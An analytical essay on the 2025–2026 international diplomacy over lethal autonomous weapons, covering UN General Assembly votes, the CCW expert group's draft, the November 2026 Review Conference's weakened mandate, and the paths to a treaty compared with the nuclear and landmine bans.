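According to the speakers' lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States all spoke after the briefing on Geneva. Russia spoke once more, on law, but the other five did not speak in any later session. The governments with the most reason to object thus left most of the discussion of substance to others. Austria spoke in nearly every session, as did several much smaller delegations, such as Costa Rica and El Salvador.

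The meeting was informal, so it could not decide anything. Kmentt said a year later that it had allowed the chair of the Geneva experts "to absorb a more diverse and comprehensive view". That modest claim is probably right. The Assembly did not order a second round.

### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

Austria's third resolution, which went through the First Committee as draft L.41, had 31 sponsors, including Austria. Twelve came from Latin America and the Caribbean, where the regional conferences had begun. Belgium was the only NATO member among the sponsors. The Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" within the Assembly's own framework, without setting a date or a format.

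In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution's text did not reflect what the group sees as most governments' wish to start negotiating urgently. It said the modest wording was an attempt to support the Geneva experts without prejudging their result.

On landmines, Austria and its partners had preferred a strong rule to wide membership. In the General Assembly, Austria has instead asked for little so that many governments can agree. This is defensible, since an Assembly resolution is not a treaty and its main value at this stage lies in the number of supporters. But the mild wording did not keep the support of the United States, which voted no in 2025 after voting yes twice. Israel moved from abstaining to voting no. The UN's account of the session, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,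 Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), lists Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as abstaining. India was no longer among the states voting no or abstaining.

The United States, Iran and Russia had asked for votes on the text or on single paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists the results. In the full Assembly, the paragraph that mentions future negotiations passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, which was 26 fewer yes votes than the whole resolution received. Most of the gap comes from delegations that did not vote on individual paragraphs, since even the least contested paragraph got only 150 yes votes. The remaining difference of about a dozen votes roughly measures how many governments will support a resolution on autonomous weapons but hesitate when it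 refers to negotiations.

The fourth draft came before the First Committee in October 2026, and 163 states voted for it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This was seven more than in the committee a year earlier and one fewer than in 2023. The committee figure should not be compared with the full Assembly's December totals. The Assembly has since been working through disarmament texts, and CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported on 4 December that it had adopted a Chinese one on the peaceful uses of technology. The Assembly may well have voted on autonomous weapons too, and the final count could be higher or lower than 163.

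### How much the votes are worth

A government that voted for these texts agreed to a report, two days of talks or a request that the Geneva experts finish their work, but did not promise to negotiate a treaty, let alone join one. The clearest example is the United States, which voted for them in 2023 and 2024 but opposed binding restrictions throughout.

The nuclear ban shows that many more states may vote for a resolution backing a treaty than join the treaty itself. On 1 December 2025, the day it adopted the third resolution on autonomous weapons, the General Assembly also called on all states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), by 119 votes to 45. Only 74 states were parties to the treaty that October, so more than 40 governments urged others to join a treaty they had not joined themselves. A resolution that asks for consultations demands much less, so it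 will presumably attract more uncommitted supporters.

Stricter measures of support give smaller numbers. According to Article 36, over 110 states had spoken in favour of a legally binding instrument by April 2024. But only 35 of that year's submissions to the Secretary-General included a clear call for one. Stop Killer Robots reports that in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva experts' draft. These counts measure different things, and a government that has not signed a statement may still agree with it. But the number of governments that would do the work of negotiating now is probably closer to 42 than to 164.

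Still, the votes have been useful to Austria. No more than six states have voted against any of the resolutions in the full Assembly, so opponents cannot plausibly claim that only a few small countries want international action. Kmentt and his colleagues can also see from the roll calls which governments are wavering, and in which direction.

The majority does not include most of the countries whose weapons a treaty would have to restrain. Human Rights Watch noted that many of the countries that voted no or abstained in 2024 had been investing heavily in military AI and related technologies, and the United States has since joined them. In November 2026, a few weeks after 163 states supported the latest draft, American and Russian opposition in Geneva helped produce an agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to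 more talks* (2026) reported.

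## Getting from a majority to treaty negotiations

Austria knew roughly how many governments wanted rules on autonomous weapons from the votes in the General Assembly. A treaty also requires some group of states to open negotiations, and the choice of forum matters a great deal because any party to the CCW can block a decision there. Opponents can only vote no or stay away if the negotiations take place in the Assembly or at a conference hosted by a friendly government.

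### The argument over consensus

Klare reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called the CCW process "a dead end because of the rule of consensus" at the 2024 Vienna conference. Kmentt was milder in his April 2026 speech, saying that "one single forum is not enough to address the full scope of issues". He complained that too few states belong to the CCW and that its experts leave out too many subjects, but he did not attack the consensus rule. He called the GGE "close to the finishing line" after ten years and hoped that its text would be the basis for negotiations. He said that the hesitation of "a few remaining countries" had to be addressed, but that "a strong and united call" from the others could provide the impetus.

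His writing on landmines implies a harsher view of the CCW, since it praises Austria and its partners for choosing a strong ban over a weaker rule that more states would join. The difference is probably tactical. By April he was Austria's ambassador in Geneva and wanted the CCW to agree to a negotiating mandate in November, so he had little to gain from calling it hopeless.

Defenders of the CCW argue that the main military powers take part in it. In May 2025, at the New York consultations, Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the convention "the international community's best opportunity to make progress" on these weapons. A year earlier, Japan's government had told the UN that rules will be effective only if the states with advanced technology agree to them. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that Russia and North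 Korea voted against the Assembly's October 2026 draft and China abstained, so a protocol without them would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours.

*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36, claims that the British-led statement was meant to stop states from discussing the issue outside Geneva. It points out that four months later, Britain did not join 42 states that offered to negotiate in the CCW, the forum Britain had praised. This doesn't prove bad faith, because a government can prefer the CCW and still think its draft isn't ready. A deeper problem with the defence of consensus is that military powers are comfortable in the CCW partly because nobody can outvote them there, and their presence is useful only if they eventually agree to something.

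### The experts' draft

The CCW's parties gave the GGE a mandate in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reprinted in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the Dutch chair worked towards this with a rolling text, a draft that he revised after each round of comments. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Until the last night, any delegation could therefore reopen a sentence that everyone had provisionally accepted.

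In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 39 parties and three observer states. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", welcomed its two-tier approach and proposed to settle any open issues during the negotiations. The 42 governments included 16 NATO members, among them France and Germany, as well as Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Campaigners who supported the draft had already accepted a large compromise, because it did not ban systems that target people.

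Two months later, the CCW's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. The parties had cut it from three days to one and dealt only with administration. Varella (2025) explains in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that some states had used procedure to prevent debate at earlier meetings, for instance by refusing to confirm the rules or blocking observers.

Support for negotiating still kept growing. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, put support at 76 states by 4 September 2026, partly because of statements by the African Group. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, more than half of its members. However, these governments had endorsed versions of the draft from before the experts' final session, which began on 31 August, and the text changed considerably that week.

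At the March session, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. This is more or less what happened when the experts adopted their report by consensus, after late-night talks in which the United States and Russia pressed for weaker language. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*.

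The Korean magazine 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) found that wording on human control and on protection had been removed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts had merely restated general principles of humanitarian law and had left out a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, although many states had supported one. These weapons are the core of what Austria wants to prohibit.

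Austria kept more of what it wanted for the regulated weapons. The experts agreed that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, be able to switch a system off where feasible, and guard against operators' tendency to trust machines too much. They also agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. All of this was non-binding. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted what had been removed but thought the text sufficient to start negotiations. That was reasonable, since negotiators could have restored the missing bans.

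### How the 2026 Review Conference changed its text

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Delegates had three proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031. It argued that states could update such a text easily and apply it without waiting for ratifications.

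On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak as an observer. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. A clear majority nevertheless backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the best account of what followed. The table follows its chronology.

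| Time | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a protocol by 2028 | A binding treaty, with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both key words now in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mainly restates existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
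| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Part of the result need not bind anyone |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, and no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for the changes up to Thursday. He attributes the last two deletions to Russia, which reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". According to delegates, the head of the Russian delegation said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. These details are second-hand because the meeting was closed, and Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. The final document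 names no objector. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the *Guardian* also attributed the collapse to Russian objections. The American role on the last night is less clear. Washington had asked for a non-binding text and did not have to accept a binding one, but nobody knows whether it would have refused one on its own.

Austria and its partners had a veto too, and campaigners had urged them to use it. In October, Stop Killer Robots called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". But the GGE's mandate was about to expire. If the conference had failed to agree, the talks in the CCW would have ended, and supporters of a treaty would have lost their main forum, while opponents would have lost very little. Under a consensus rule, the side content with the status quo can therefore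 wait while the other side keeps lowering its own demands. The table shows the treaty's supporters doing this for about two days.

The adopted text is somewhat better than the word "elaborate" suggests. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts must write an instrument specifying which principles of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. Until now they only had to collect elements for one. They must also consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed, and report in 2028, as Schialer had proposed. The first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

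The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The ICRC is right on the main question, because the experts need consensus both for the instrument and for any recommendation to make it binding. Løvold and the Associated Press credit the seven-state proposal to governments and do not describe what Kmentt did at the conference.

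### The routes now open

The simplest course is to continue in the CCW until 2028. For this to produce a protocol, the experts would have to agree on a draft and its legal status, and the parties would then have to adopt it, all without an objection. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is a good precedent. It banned them before any army had used them and had 111 parties by May 2026. But Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the newest protocol dates from 2003. Russia and the United States would at least take part in the talks, and even a voluntary text would commit them politically to some limits. The danger is that supporters spend two more years on a draft and then face the same veto, while armies buy weapons they will be reluctant to give up.

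Supporters could also force negotiations inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the others for their views. If a majority agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65 parties, and 70 had backed negotiations by September. But some of those 70 might not sign a letter calling for a conference. The original 42 had offered to negotiate "within the CCW", where most of them expected to work by consensus, and many would hesitate to overrule the United States this way.

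None of the five existing protocols came about through such a majority request. Article 8 also provides that states adopt new protocols the same way as the convention, which they agreed by consensus in 1980, so opponents could still claim a veto at the end. Even so, this route is the least demanding for wavering governments because they could stay in the forum they prefer, and nobody could prevent the negotiations from starting.

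The General Assembly offers a cleaner way around the veto. It could vote to convene a conference, as it did for the nuclear ban. That would take a majority of the states voting, or two thirds if the Assembly treated the matter as important. In 2013 it also adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the conference that negotiated it. In October 2026, 163 states supported and five opposed a text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". To use the Assembly route, supporters would now have to ask the same governments to negotiate outside the CCW.

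An Assembly conference would include states outside the CCW, and it could cover policing and human rights, as Kmentt wants. But the majority would shrink, because some European governments would probably argue that the CCW should be given its two years. The United States and Russia could also stay away.

Finally, a group of governments could hold a conference of their own, as they did for the Ottawa Convention on landmines and, in the "Oslo Process", for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. This takes a host, money and a core group of committed states. The organisers choose the decision rule and can write the strongest text, but the treaty may end up with the fewest members. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on what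 the CCW produces by 2028 and on whether the majority is willing to act. Løvold thinks the supporters have no reason to wait.

### How far the nuclear parallel holds

Kmentt and his colleagues have repeated much of the nuclear campaign, though they have not yet taken the step that led to a treaty.

| Step | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground with the main powers | Sentence on humanitarian consequences, 2010 | The experts' elements, 2026 |
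| Conferences | Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna, 2013–2014 | Five regional conferences and Vienna, 2023–2024 |
| Commitment by supporters | Humanitarian Pledge, more than 120 states | No pledge; 76 states ready to negotiate on the Geneva draft |
| Preparatory talks at the UN | Working group, 2016 | Two days of consultations, 2025 |
| Negotiating mandate | Assembly resolution, 2016 | None |

The comparison with the Humanitarian Pledge is weakest on what supporters committed to. The pledge left open where governments would act, but the 76 states endorsed a particular draft, and many tied their support to a forum where Russia can block it.

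The nuclear powers boycotted the negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty, leaving its supporters to draft the text. Russia and the United States, which oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons, have attended those talks and worked on the text line by line, which has been far more effective than a boycott. At the experts' March 2026 session, Russia spoke more often than any other state, with Austria second, according to Automated Decision Research.

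The nature of the weapons also makes the task harder. A nuclear warhead is a distinct object, so a treaty can forbid states to have one. An autonomous weapon may be acceptable in some places but not others, so negotiators need rules about use, which are harder to explain to the public than a ban and leave more room for excuses.

Autonomous weapons are also easier to produce than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make and inspectors can look for. Autonomous drones can run on cheap parts sold for civilian use, so dozens of states can build them. This makes a treaty harder to enforce, but it also gives countries outside the great powers something to give up. Nearly all the states that joined the nuclear ban had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had no weapons to give up when they joined. A medium-sized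 country that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons might have to cancel a purchase, so it would be slower to sign, but its signature would have more practical effect.

Campaigners can no longer count on banning these weapons before anyone uses them. The reported attacks in Ukraine strengthen the humanitarian case for a ban, but they also give armies a reason to keep weapons that work. Landmines are a closer precedent than nuclear weapons because armies used landmines widely and many still gave them up.

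### A treaty without Russia and the United States

Supporters would answer that such a treaty can still change conduct through stigma, as Kmentt argues the landmine ban did. Austria (2026) told a July meeting on the cluster munitions treaty that the treaty "has saved countless lives", although the United States and Russia never joined it. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because no one can count the attacks the treaty may have prevented.

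A treaty could also affect the United States in more practical ways. Sixteen NATO members joined the 2025 statement. If most of them joined a treaty, American commanders would have to plan joint operations with allies who could not use certain weapons or settings, and American companies would have a reason to build systems those allies could legally buy.

Sceptics can point to the record of existing bans. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026), published on a site that favours such treaties, reports that the nuclear-armed states have raised spending on their arsenals. A working paper for the 2026 review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) lists slower accessions, the withdrawal of one member, and continued use, transfer and production of the weapons. Stigma would probably be weaker still for autonomous weapons, since violations are so hard to see.

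Russia is very unlikely to change how it fights in Ukraine because of a treaty it has rejected. A treaty could affect countries that buy their drones abroad, but that would depend on the sellers. China, Israel and Turkey all export military drones, and none of them voted for the Assembly's 2025 resolution. If they also stayed out of the treaty, a government that wanted autonomous weapons could still buy them.
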